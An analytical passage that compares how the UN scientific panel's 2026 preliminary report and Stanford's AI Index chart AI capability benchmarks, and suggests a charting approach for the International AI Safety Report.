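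The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, uses both separate benchmark charts and a combined index. One chart shows the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath separately. Another shows the Epoch Capabilities Index beside METR's time horizon and marks an acceleration in each, with the index's growth rising from 8.1 to 15.3 points a year and the time horizon's doubling time falling from 6.6 to 4.6 months.

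The panel needed a combined index so that it didn't have to choose between a benchmark whose scores had levelled off and one whose scores were rising fast. GPQA Diamond had reached about 95% and could hardly rise further, while FrontierMath had gone from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. That 19% is nearly double the roughly 10% that Bengio and colleagues gave for the start of that year, so the two reports' FrontierMath scores aren't directly comparable.

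The panel's index chart also has weaknesses. It starts in 2022, although Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the caption omits this warning. According to the heading, capabilities have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024, but the panel's text more carefully describes progress as "potentially accelerating".

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of AI, instead put tests ranging from image classification to PhD-level science questions on one chart in its 2025 edition by expressing each score as a percentage of the human baseline. This gives readers a familiar reference point and keeps the fields separate. But an inaccurate baseline can make a line cross 100% too early or too late, and a baseline drawn from only a handful of students, like the one for MATH, may be inaccurate.

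Of these approaches, the UN panel's combination would suit the International AI Safety Report best. An index is better than four separate lines for judging whether progress is speeding up, which is the question the capability chapter most needs to answer, but it is worse for judging what AI can do and can't replace results on particular skills. The next edition could chart the index from 2023 with its 90% intervals, next to separate lines for a few fields. At least one should be a field where computers can't easily mark the answers, because the index is least informative about progress there.
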